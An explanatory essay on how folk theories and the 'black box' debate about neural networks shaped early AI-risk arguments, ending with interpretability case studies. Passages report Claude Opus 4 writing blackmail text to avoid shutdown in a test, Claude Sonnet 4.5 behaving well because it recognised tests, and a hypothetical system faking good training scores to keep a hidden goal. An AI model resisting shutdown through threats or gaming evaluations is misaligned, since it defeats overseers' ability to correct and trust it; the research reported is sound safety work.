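# What AI practitioners believed about neural networks, and how it shaped the early debate about AI risk

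## Neural networks, folk theories and the early debate about AI risk

Between about 2000 and 2017, computer scientists, engineers and programmers argued about AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence would escape human control, with catastrophic results. Nobody had built the systems in dispute, so people reasoned from the software they knew. During the 2010s, that increasingly meant neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends mostly on many numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts. Some said that such a program is a black box, so no one could be sure what it would do. Others said that a program does only what its programmers tell it to do, so there was little to fear. People picked up such claims from one another in offices, comment threads and opinion columns, and repeated them, seldom having tested them.

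### What people write and what training sets

Take a very small spam filter. Each message reaches it as two numbers: how many links the message contains, and a 1 if the sender is in the user's address book or a 0 if not. The programmer writes one formula:

score = (a × links) + (b × known sender)

A message that scores above 0.5 goes to the spam folder. The weights, a and b, are the numbers in the program that training will adjust. Both start at zero, so at first every message scores zero and none goes to the spam folder.

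The programmer also writes a rule for changing the weights, and training means running this rule over examples. After each example message, the program subtracts its score from the right answer (1 for spam, 0 for ordinary mail). It then multiplies that difference by 0.1 and by each input, and adds each result to the matching weight.

Suppose the first example is spam from a stranger, with three links. It scores 0 and should have scored 1, so a rises by 0.1 × 1 × 3, to 0.3. The weight b stays at zero because its input was zero. The second example is a friend's message with two links. It scores 0.6, high enough for the filter to mark it as spam, and should have scored 0. So a falls by 0.12, to 0.18, and b falls by 0.06, to −0.06. The spam now scores 0.54 and the friend's message 0.30, and the filter sorts both correctly.

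Running the same code on the same two messages in the opposite order produces a different filter. The friend's message now comes first, correctly scores 0, and changes nothing. The spam then raises *a* to 0.3 and training ends, leaving a filter that puts the friend's message in the spam folder. People wrote the formula, the rule and the threshold, and chose the examples, but training produced the values 0.18 and −0.06, which determine what happens to the friend's mail.

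This filter is only a single unit of a neural network. A full network arranges many units in layers, and each layer's outputs pass through a simple non-linear step before becoming the next layer's inputs. Without that step, the whole network would be equivalent to one weighted sum. The filter has just two weights, so anyone can see from them that links count towards spam and a known sender counts slightly against. When a network has billions of weights, a person can learn almost nothing about what it does by reading them one by one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

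The same holds for the large language models behind today's chatbots. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that such a model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to improve those predictions, and afterward the weights stay fixed. When developers later want the model to be more polite or more careful, they usually train it further, which changes the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. A finished product also contains a good deal of ordinary hand-written code, such as filters, a user interface and connections to other software, but there is usually no line of code that makes the model give a particular answer.

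### Folk theories, including those of experts

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how something works, which people use and pass on without testing it systematically. The term comes from cognitive science, and researchers who study how people use technology have applied it to the hidden algorithms of social media. For example, a user who notices that the feed shows mostly people whose posts the user comments on might conclude that commenting determines whose posts appear. For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. They wrote each factor that a participant mentioned on an index card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform decides who sees what. A similar study of 40 Facebook users, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, found ten folk theories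 of the news feed.

DeVito and colleagues count such a theory as good enough if it is useful, whether or not anybody could prove it. It might, for example, help a user get the right posts in front of the right friends. People revise or drop theories that stop working. They also hold several at once that do not quite fit together.

That research contrasts folk theories with the real knowledge that experts have. Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science and technology, had already used the term differently. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) he applied it to scientists, policy makers and commentators, whose generalisations about new technology grew out of their work and guided what they did next. A blog post, *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), quotes his description of a folk theory as "based in some experience, but not necessarily systematically checked". One of his examples concerns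 a Michael Crichton thriller about runaway nanotechnology. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a physicist's summary of the paper, insiders widely feared that a film of the book would turn the public against their field, though the public was far less afraid than they supposed.

That example may be too easy, because nanotechnologists have no special training in public opinion. Programmers' beliefs about programming are a harder test. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016), in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, asked developers at Microsoft how far they agreed with sixteen claims about software quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 564 replied. They agreed most that code reviews improve quality (4.48 on average), which decades of research support. They agreed least that fixing a defect is riskier than adding a feature (2.63), although earlier studies had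 found strong evidence for it. They also strongly agreed (4.18) that coding standards help, but the researchers could find only one published study on the question, and it showed little benefit. Asked where their strongest opinions came from, the developers picked personal experience 1,033 times, their peers 674 times and research papers 257 times.

Trained people hold folk theories about their own trade, and some of those theories are right. Calling a belief a folk theory describes how someone came to hold it and doesn't tell us whether it is true. Lin argues that in AI, too, "folk" refers to the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it, and that researchers can hold an informal account alongside a technical one.

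People who build neural networks have had particular reason to work this way, because their methods often succeeded before anyone could say why. In December 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi said at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Benjamin Recht discussed batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the numbers passing between layers during training. They wrote that they did not understand it, but that "it works amazingly well in practice". Yann LeCun of Facebook replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and wrong, since engineers have almost always built things before theorists explained them. His examples, quoted in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), include the telescope and the steam engine. One contributor to *Perspectives on the State and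 Future of Deep Learning* (2023) credits practitioners with strong intuitions about design choices and cites their continued success as evidence.

That defence is good but limited. A practitioner with a bad hunch about batch normalisation may find out within days, when the network trains poorly. A bad hunch about machines far more capable than any in existence met no such correction, and good intuitions about building image classifiers did not guarantee good intuitions about those machines. Experts may also be poor judges of where their knowledge stops. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) describes experiments in which expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, and they were then surprised when they tried to write out a full explanation. Educated people judged their understanding of most topics accurately but overrated their understanding of the subject they had studied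 most.

Lin describes how a sound observation can turn into a misleading theory. Someone identifies a real feature of current systems, a phrase for it catches on, and people who have forgotten the original argument use the phrase to explain what the systems are or could ever become. "Stochastic parrots," for example, began as shorthand for a broad critique of large language models and ended up as a verdict on what they are. Lin writes about the 2020s, but "black box" and "it only does what we program it to do" were open to the same misuse much earlier.

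### Where and when people argued

The debate about AI risk began before neural networks became its main subject. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote a paper for NASA predicting machines that would surpass humans, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces much later thinking back to it. In the early 2000s the discussion took place on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4. It moved to blogs, where the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, and then to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. There was little academic work on the subject, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) lists conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. Neural networks were only one approach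 to AI in those years. They became the dominant one after 2012, when a network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the subject reached a much larger public. The book's two central claims, as Brundage sets them out, are that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, and that many different goals give a system reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as its own survival and more resources. Neither claim depends on how people build the system, so a critic who knew a lot about neural networks did not automatically have a reply.

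Warnings from famous people followed. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) records that Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and that Bill Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, released an open letter that many AI researchers signed. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, most of which had gone to 37 projects by the time of Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The letter is weaker evidence of alarm than its fame suggests, because a person could sign it without expecting a catastrophe. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), it called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely. That summer thousands of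 researchers signed another of the institute's letters, but it was about autonomous weapons.

The replies came quickly and varied widely in quality. Brundage complained about opinion pieces that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do, when Bostrom's point was that keeping highly intelligent systems safe was a large enough problem to deserve serious research already, even if such systems were decades away or more. Other critics engaged with the book. Hanson argued that innovation is spread across many people and firms, so no single project could improve itself vastly faster than everybody else. Katja Grace, a researcher writing on LessWrong, found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakened one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, suspected that growing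 complexity might limit machine intelligence, and remarked that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not super-intelligent.

None of these three objections depends on whether anyone can understand or verify a neural network. A person could doubt the danger on economic or computational grounds and have no view about black boxes, so scepticism did not necessarily come from folk theories about software. Still, Fisher and Severini conclude that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ more in their "heuristics, metaphors, and 'folk theories'" than in their technical knowledge. Their subject is how far AI will change the world, not whether it is dangerous, but many of the same people took part in both debates.

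### What forum threads, interviews and surveys can show

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly publications that systematically develop the sceptics' case; the critics wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and social media posts. Anyone who wants to know what practitioners believed therefore has to read informal material and keep in mind that some of it is weak evidence.

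A forum thread records when an argument was made, how it was worded and how people replied, but not how many programmers agreed with it. Aniche, Treude and colleagues (2018), in *How Modern News Aggregators Help Development Communities Shape and Share Knowledge*, studied two of the places where programmers talk: Hacker News, a technology news site, and r/programming, a section of Reddit. Hacker News had 3.5 million visitors from the United States in a month, so a thread with three hundred comments records the views of a small fraction of its readers, and not all programmers read the site. People also post to promote their own work, as 18 of the 22 active r/programming members interviewed for the study said they did on such sites. Each site's rules also affected what was discussed. The front page of r/programming warned that a link without code in it probably did not belong there, which would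 have kept out many essays on superintelligence, whereas Hacker News welcomed anything its users found interesting.

Readers of signed commentary know who is speaking and what that person has worked on. But editors seek out prominent and quotable people, and a columnist may be alone in holding a view.

In an interview, a researcher can ask what someone means by a word and then press for reasons, which isn't reliably possible in a discussion thread. But interview samples are small and unrepresentative. The 28 people who sorted cards for DeVito and colleagues were aged 19 to 25 and came from in and around one American university, so the study can show what kinds of theory people hold but not how common each is. Aniche and colleagues wrote to the 229 most active posters on r/programming, and about one in ten agreed to talk.

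Only surveys can show what proportion of practitioners hold a belief, and only if the people who answer resemble those who do not. The Microsoft survey went to about 2,500 staff, and 22 per cent replied. It also shows that counting opinions may reveal little about their subject. Staff on one very large project tended to reject the claim that teams spread across several sites write code as good as teams in one place, while staff on another tended to accept it. Devanbu and colleagues then examined the records of both projects and found that distance had made very little difference to quality in either.

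## What people mean by calling a neural network a black box

Engineers call a device a black box when they know what goes in and what comes out, but nothing about what happens in between. The owners of a neural network have every weight on disk and can record every multiplication, so for them, at least, it isn't literally a black box. But people also say "black box" when a company won't reveal its data, when they can't follow the mathematics, when even experts can't explain an output, or when a program has surprised them. Many arguments about whether networks are opaque start when one person makes one of these complaints and another answers a different one.

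### Four complaints about one public model

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Companies and governments keep some systems secret on purpose. Many people lack the technical training to read a system even when they can see it. And some opacity comes from how machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which people use them. In everyday use, "black box" can also mean that nobody can predict what the system will do.

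It helps to apply all four to a single case. Suppose a developer has published the weights and training code of a large language model online, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model.

Publication ends most of the secrecy, though perhaps not all. The developer may have withheld the training text or the rules staff used to filter it. A bank that builds a loan adviser on the model may add its own hidden instructions, and a customer it turns down won't find them on the public website. The developer and the bank chose to keep this information secret and could choose to disclose it.

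People can also overcome a lack of technical training. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges writes that a determined reader of the code would learn how the network's matrices (grids of numbers) fit together, and the calculus and objective used to train it. Somebody had to write all of this down to create the model.

The same reader then opens the file of weights and finds billions of unlabelled numbers. Gyges, who can write out the equation for training, describes asking a chatbot for a poem about bees in a particular metre. The poem came because Gyges asked for it and the training text contained both poems and bees, but Gyges can't say how the matrices produced it. Each word depended on every word of the request, the words before it, a small random factor and the weights, which is too much for anyone to hold in mind. Publishing the weights lets more people work on the problem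 but doesn't make the numbers easier to read.

The public model is only partly predictable. If a user fixes the random factor and keeps the same hardware and software, the model should give the same poem for the same request every time, so anyone can find out what it does with a given request by running it. But as Gyges notes, nobody can work out the poem in advance by reading the training code. Nobody can run the model on every possible request either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^47 requests that are only ten fragments long.

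People can understand how a system works without being able to predict what it will do, and the reverse is also true. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, obeys equations that a physics student can derive, but a tiny difference in how someone releases it soon leads to a completely different swing. Doctors can predict fairly well what many of the drugs they prescribe will do, although nobody knows exactly how those drugs work at the molecular level. Whether a network's outputs surprise people is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone understands it.

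Even the opacity that comes from the network itself may be of more than one kind. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard distinguishes two kinds and argues that each stems from just one of five common properties of such networks. If so, a technique that reduces one kind may not reduce the other.

### How "we know how it works" and "nobody knows how it works" can both be true

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that anyone trying to understand an information-processing system should describe it at three levels. The computational level is what the system computes, such as the sum of two numbers, and why. The algorithmic level is the steps it follows and how it represents information. The implementation level is the machinery that carries out those steps, such as nerve cells, gears, or code running on a chip.

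Two programs can add whole numbers from 0 to 99 using different algorithms. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 possible pairs. The other adds the units, carries if necessary, and moves one column to the left, until it runs out of columns. Both do the same job and can run on the same laptop, and testing them on every pair in the range would reveal no difference. But given 347 + 585, the program that carries gets 932, while the other has no entry to look up. Predicting how a program will behave beyond the cases already tried requires knowing about its algorithm. In this example, neither the job description nor the laptop's specifications would help.

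Developers of a neural network know the computational level reasonably well, because they wrote down the objective. They know the implementation level completely, including the exact value of every weight. They mostly do not know the algorithm, because during training they supply inputs and score outputs but never specify how the network should get from one to the other. The network might memorise answers, calculate them, or use some mixture that no programmer would have thought of.

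So an engineer and a colleague can both be right when the engineer says we know exactly how networks work, meaning the arithmetic, and the colleague replies that nobody knows, meaning the algorithm. They would hardly disagree about the two-weight spam filter described earlier, because reading its two weights is the same as reading its algorithm.

One weakness of Marr's scheme is that it encourages people to assume there is always a tidy recipe at the middle level. Gyges doubts this. If every part of a network contributes to the result, the only correct explanation of what it does might be the whole network, which no one could take in. Researchers have worked out the steps behind some narrow behaviours, so this can't be true of everything networks do, but it might still be true of a good deal of it.

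### The argument that networks are not opaque

Some researchers think the talk of black boxes is a mistake. In May 2026, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel of Radboud University in the Netherlands called it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They object to extending mysterianism, the view that people can never understand the human mind, to machines that engineers made.

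Guest and colleagues first argue that people know the mechanical structure of neural networks because they designed and built them. That is true of the layers, the units and the training rule, but not in the same sense of the weights. Training set those, and they make one network write poems and another of the same design write computer code. Guest and colleagues add that people know what a network is for and which mathematical function, from inputs to target outputs, its builders want it to approximate. This is knowledge at Marr's computational level, and nobody in the dispute seems to deny that people have it.

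They also deny that unpredictability is special to neural networks. All computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", will sometimes behave in ways that people cannot predict or control, yet experts understand them. This is a good answer to the popular inference that if a network surprised its makers, they must not understand it. But it removes only one argument for opacity, since a network still consists of billions of unlabelled numbers.

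*We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, a reply that appeared in June 2026, grants that people understand networks at Marr's top and bottom levels but holds that they don't at the middle one. It also takes up perhaps the most interesting argument in the preprint. If people understand how a single unit works, Guest and colleagues ask, what changes when there are hundreds or thousands?

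What changes is that a group of units can do things that no single unit can, and a spam filter is enough to show it. Suppose a user wants to catch messages that contain a link or an attachment, but to let through messages that contain both or neither. A single unit computes

score = (a × link) + (b × attachment)

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and anything above 0.5 goes to the spam folder. To catch a message with only a link, a must be greater than 0.5. To catch one with only an attachment, b must be greater than 0.5. But then a message with both scores more than 1, and the filter catches that too. No choice of weights will do the job. Three units can manage it: one responds to either feature, another responds only when both are present, and the last subtracts the second result from the first. With other weights, the same three units would do some quite different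 job, and nobody could tell which from knowing how a unit multiplies and adds.

Computer scientists have proved much stronger results of this kind. A large enough network can approximate practically any function from inputs to outputs, and a network that runs in a loop, taking its earlier output as input, can in principle carry out any algorithm that a computer can. It is still an open question whether training finds such algorithms or something cruder. According to the reply, this uncertainty is a sign that people do not understand what they have built, much as physicists who knew how one particle moves still had a great deal to learn about how large collections of particles behave.

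Guest and colleagues do accept that the data a network holds in compressed form is unknown. They see a network as rather like a database, and think researchers should study what people put into it. According to the June reply, compression is itself the work of an algorithm. In 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the example of a file containing a million sums. The most efficient way to compress it would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. A list of the sums and a calculator can both reproduce the file, but only the calculator can solve a new sum. Calling the unknown part data therefore doesn't settle the question about algorithms.

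Finally, Guest and colleagues say that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these claims, and that people have co-opted the word to sell AI by making it mysterious. The June reply partly agrees. A chief executive may well say "we don't understand it" to make a product sound impressive, and enthusiasts sometimes reason that since nobody knows how these models work, they might be conscious. The reply rejects that inference but maintains that people really don't know how the models work. This seems right, since a statement can be true even if people misuse it.

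Before this exchange, in the 2010s, people sometimes said that nobody could discover, even in principle, why a network had made a decision. This was wrong. If a network refuses a prisoner parole, for example, an engineer can write out the entire calculation: 0.79 times one factor, plus 0.02 times a combination of three others, and so on for a thousand more terms. That explanation is exact and complete, but it is useless to the prisoner, who wants reasons in ordinary words, few enough to remember, with the irrelevant ones left out. There may be no account of the network's behaviour that meets all those conditions and is still accurate. People who called networks transparent meant that the calculation could be written out, while those who called them opaque meant that it didn't give someone like the prisoner an explanation they could use.

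*Deep neural networks are not opaque* makes the same denial on theoretical grounds. In response to Yudkowsky's remark that the matrices in networks are opaque, it cites a book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin on the mathematics of deep learning. Such a theory might explain much about why training works without showing what steps a particular network goes through to write about bees and clover.

### Amodei's admission and a critic of it

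The best-known statement that nobody understands these systems came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes and sells the chatbot Claude. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that outsiders were right to find this alarming. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. But when a language model summarises a financial document, according to Amodei, nobody can say at a precise level why it chooses one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

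A footnote makes the claim much narrower. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. The developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis. In both cases the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain. The footnote also lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, such as economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain. Amodei and Guest therefore disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Both say that developers know how a model is built and trained. Amodei is alarmed by how little that reveals about the result, while Guest and colleagues think it is enough to count as understanding.

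Amodei also calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That claim is harder to defend, because medicine has long relied on drugs that nobody could fully explain. The contrast with ordinary software is much easier to defend.

In the essay, Amodei draws several conclusions about danger from this opacity. If developers can't see the mechanism behind a model's behaviour, they can't reliably predict whether it will act in ways they never intended, and so can't rule it out. They also have to find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to reveal dangerous information, by trial and error. But Amodei thinks opacity also makes it harder for worried people to prove their case. Because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" in a plan to seize power, the case for that risk rests on theoretical arguments, which some people find thoroughly convincing and others find laughable.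 He sympathises with both reactions and suspects that this is one reason the debate became so polarised. His use of the black box is more careful than most because it explains both why people might worry and why those who do have had trouble producing evidence.

Amodei hoped that interpretability research would eventually work like an MRI scan for AI, and predicted that it would reliably diagnose problems within five to ten years. But he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more interpretability research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China, which he thought could give researchers more time.

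Some of those requests would also suit an American AI company. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, is suspicious of calling neural networks black boxes. Salvaggio concedes that Amodei is accurate about the inner workings of networks, but objects to how the industry and the press use the phrase.

In one example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by having it act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that the engineer was having an affair. In 84 per cent of runs it produced text describing blackmail, and news reports connected the result with the mystery of the black box. Salvaggio sees little mystery in it, because the testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and it produced language that suited the story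 they had set up. On this account, the statistics by which a model links words remain opaque, but people should not mistake that opacity for a hidden moral life.

Saying that the model produces text that fits the scenario is a fair warning about how to read the result, but it is too loose to serve as an explanation. An assistant that accepts being shut down would fit the scenario just as well, so the claim doesn't explain why the figure is 84 per cent rather than 16. A company about to give such a model access to real email would want to know where the figure comes from, whether or not anyone calls the behaviour a moral choice.

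Salvaggio is much more convincing in separating interpretability from transparency. A company could publish its training data, the criteria it used to assess that data, and the hidden instructions it puts before every conversation, all without a scientific breakthrough. According to Salvaggio, AI ethics campaigners who attacked black boxes years ago wanted this kind of disclosure, for instance about the systems banks used for loan decisions. If the public comes to believe that the obstacle is the mathematics, companies may find it easier to keep quiet about things they know. Salvaggio adds that the myth shifts fear from these systems' effects on people today to imagined future machines. That may be true of some of the publicity, but it isn't relevant to whether the future machines would be dangerous.

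### Are neural networks "white boxes"?

In 2023 Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that human brains are black boxes and neural networks are white boxes, because developers have "full read-write access to their internals". Belrose and another researcher, Quintin Pope, developed the idea later that year in the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

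The argument starts from how little anyone can observe in a living brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and electrodes can follow only a tiny fraction of them. Parents and teachers have to shape children from outside, through example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers have far better tools for shaping a network. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for every weight at once, which way to change it to improve the network's performance on any measure the developers choose. They adjust all the weights slightly in those directions and repeat.

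Belrose also thinks that a network could hardly fool this procedure. A hidden plan to kill people would play a part in the network's calculation without helping it score well. Training tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, so it would almost certainly make such a plan less likely. Belrose finds further support in the brain, whose reward system also adjusts connections directly, using crude signals, and reliably gives people empathy for their friends and an instinct to care for their children.

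Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". Soares thought that having the weights was a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. Soares also expected that people who began to understand networks would learn to make them more capable before they learned to make them safe.

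Pope answered in the comments that Soares had missed the point. Pope said the phrase "white box" had almost nothing to do with interpretability and referred to a way of training that gives better control even if the person using it has no idea how the system works inside. This shifts the argument to whether developers need to understand a network to control it. Pope denied that they do, while accepting that they might not understand it, which is what most people mean when they call a network a black box.

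Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box", and offered two statements that all sides should be able to accept. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it doesn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left could probably explain the fault fairly soon. The second is that developers can look at any weight in a language model and train it by backpropagation, which no one can do with a mouse's brain. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, thinks that neither statement alone should make anyone hopeful or fearful about AI.

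The public model on the website meets the white-box test. Anyone who downloads it and has enough computing power can change every weight, whether to make the model more honest or to remove its safeguards, without knowing how it works. This access gives power to whoever holds the weights, but it doesn't determine how they will use it.

Developers can adjust everything in a neural network but understand little of it, so it is unclear whether they can be confident in the system they end up with. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* gives the main objection to such confidence. Suppose a capable system has a goal unrelated to human welfare and works out that it must score well in training to achieve it. The system will then score well, and training will improve its ability to do so without putting any particular pressure on the goal to change.

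The spam filter is a simple example of how a fault can survive a training procedure that has access to every weight. Its training rule leaves a weight unchanged whenever that weight's input is zero. Suppose the weight for known senders had started at −5 by accident, and every example message came from a stranger. Training would bring the weight for links to a value that sorted the examples correctly, say 0.18 as before, but would leave the other weight at −5. If a spammer then took over a friend's account and sent a message with ten links, the score would be 10 × 0.18 − 5, or −3.2, and the message would go to the inbox.

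Pope and Belrose argue that in a large network, training can dismantle the machinery behind a secret plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. This might happen because the same weights take part in many tasks, but it can't happen in the filter, where the weight for known senders has only one use. The filter is proof that a fault can survive training, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would. Byrnes notes that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, and thinks that AI trained in a more brain-like way might do the same. Developers can't tell from read-write access alone whether training has removed a fault from a network they have just finished training or left it in place. To find out, they have to test the network in situations that the training left out, or work out what its weights are doing.

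## What researchers found when they looked inside networks

Some people took "black box" to mean that training leaves only numbers that happen to work, which a person could study for years without learning anything useful. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture instead that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new cases. They think that without this conjecture there would be little hope for interpretability, the research that tries to explain in human terms what a trained network computes.

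Researchers can at least test the conjecture under better conditions than most scientists have. With the full access to a network's internals that Belrose described, they can repeat an experiment and get identical results, and they can change any part of the network while it runs.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) uses an image model called CLIP to show the limits of explaining a single output. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Software that highlights the important parts of a picture would have pointed to the label, but it would not have shown why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's units found some that respond both to pictures and to written words, which allowed them to explain the mistake and predict what other labels would do.

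### Finding a concept and changing it

When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number. These numbers are called the network's activity, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. Researchers often look for a concept in a particular mixture of units, called a direction.

Suppose a layer has three units. Their average outputs are 2, 1 and 4 over many sentences about the sea, and 1, 1 and 1 over other sentences. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the direction (1, 0, 3). To score a new sentence, a researcher multiplies each unit's output by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The average sea sentence scores 14 and the average other sentence scores 4, so a new sentence that scores 11 is probably about the sea.

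So far this is only a correlation. The direction might track the colour blue instead of the sea, or the rest of the network might not use it. The researcher therefore predicts what will happen, then subtracts a multiple of (1, 0, 3) from the layer's activity while the network is running. If the researcher is right about the direction, the network should stop writing about the sea and carry on normally with everything else. The researcher can compare this with a change of the same size in a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a network.

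Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, applied this kind of test to an odd failure in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. The researchers traced the fall to attention, the part of a language model that brings information from earlier words to the current one. Activity associated with harm combined with activity associated with refusal to keep the model from attending to the correct answer. To test this explanation, they turned down a single refusal feature (a feature is a direction that seems to stand for one concept), and accuracy rose to 93 per cent. This supports their account, though a few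 wrong answers remain unexplained.

The same method has helped test a model before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. An Anthropic team found a direction that tracked this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The correction was only partial, so 8 per cent may not be the true rate, but it is a better estimate than zero.

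### A network that adds on a circle

Turning one feature up or down shows that it matters, but it doesn't show every step the network takes from input to output. Researchers have worked out all the steps for a small network that does clock arithmetic. On a clock with hours numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. They gave their main network the answers for 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, without telling it how to add. It learned to place each number on a circle and add by rotating.

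To illustrate the method with seven numbers, suppose 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, so that 5 is five sevenths of a turn from 0 and 4 is four sevenths. Adding 5 and 4 means making one rotation after the other, for a total of nine sevenths of a turn, which ends at 2. Because each full turn returns to the starting point, the network gets the remainder without having to divide.

The network stores a position on the circle as a cosine and a sine, and combines two positions with a formula from school trigonometry:

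cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 5, the cosine is −0.22 and the sine is −0.97. For 4, the cosine is −0.90 and the sine is −0.43. The formula gives about −0.22, the cosine of two sevenths of a turn. Five sevenths of a turn has the same cosine, so the network also needs the matching formula for the sine. That gives +0.97, which shows that the answer is 2 rather than 5.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score proportional to

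cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added, *p* is the number of hours on the clock, and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers sit round the circle in order, and with *k* = 2 each step covers twice the distance. For the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of *p*, so the angle is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. No other answer reaches 1 as long as *p* is prime and *k* is not a multiple of it. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

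| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Two frequencies separate the right answer from the others much more clearly than one, because a wrong answer that does well at one frequency tends to do badly at another. This matters more on a circle of 113 numbers, where the best wrong answer scores 0.998 with any single frequency. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

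Nanda and colleagues might have read the circles into the numbers, so they tested their explanation by changing parts of the network. When they replaced its output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its error went down. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with simple formulas, each built from one frequency, the error rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not fall. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, whereas removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. When they blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the middle layer to the output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal odds.

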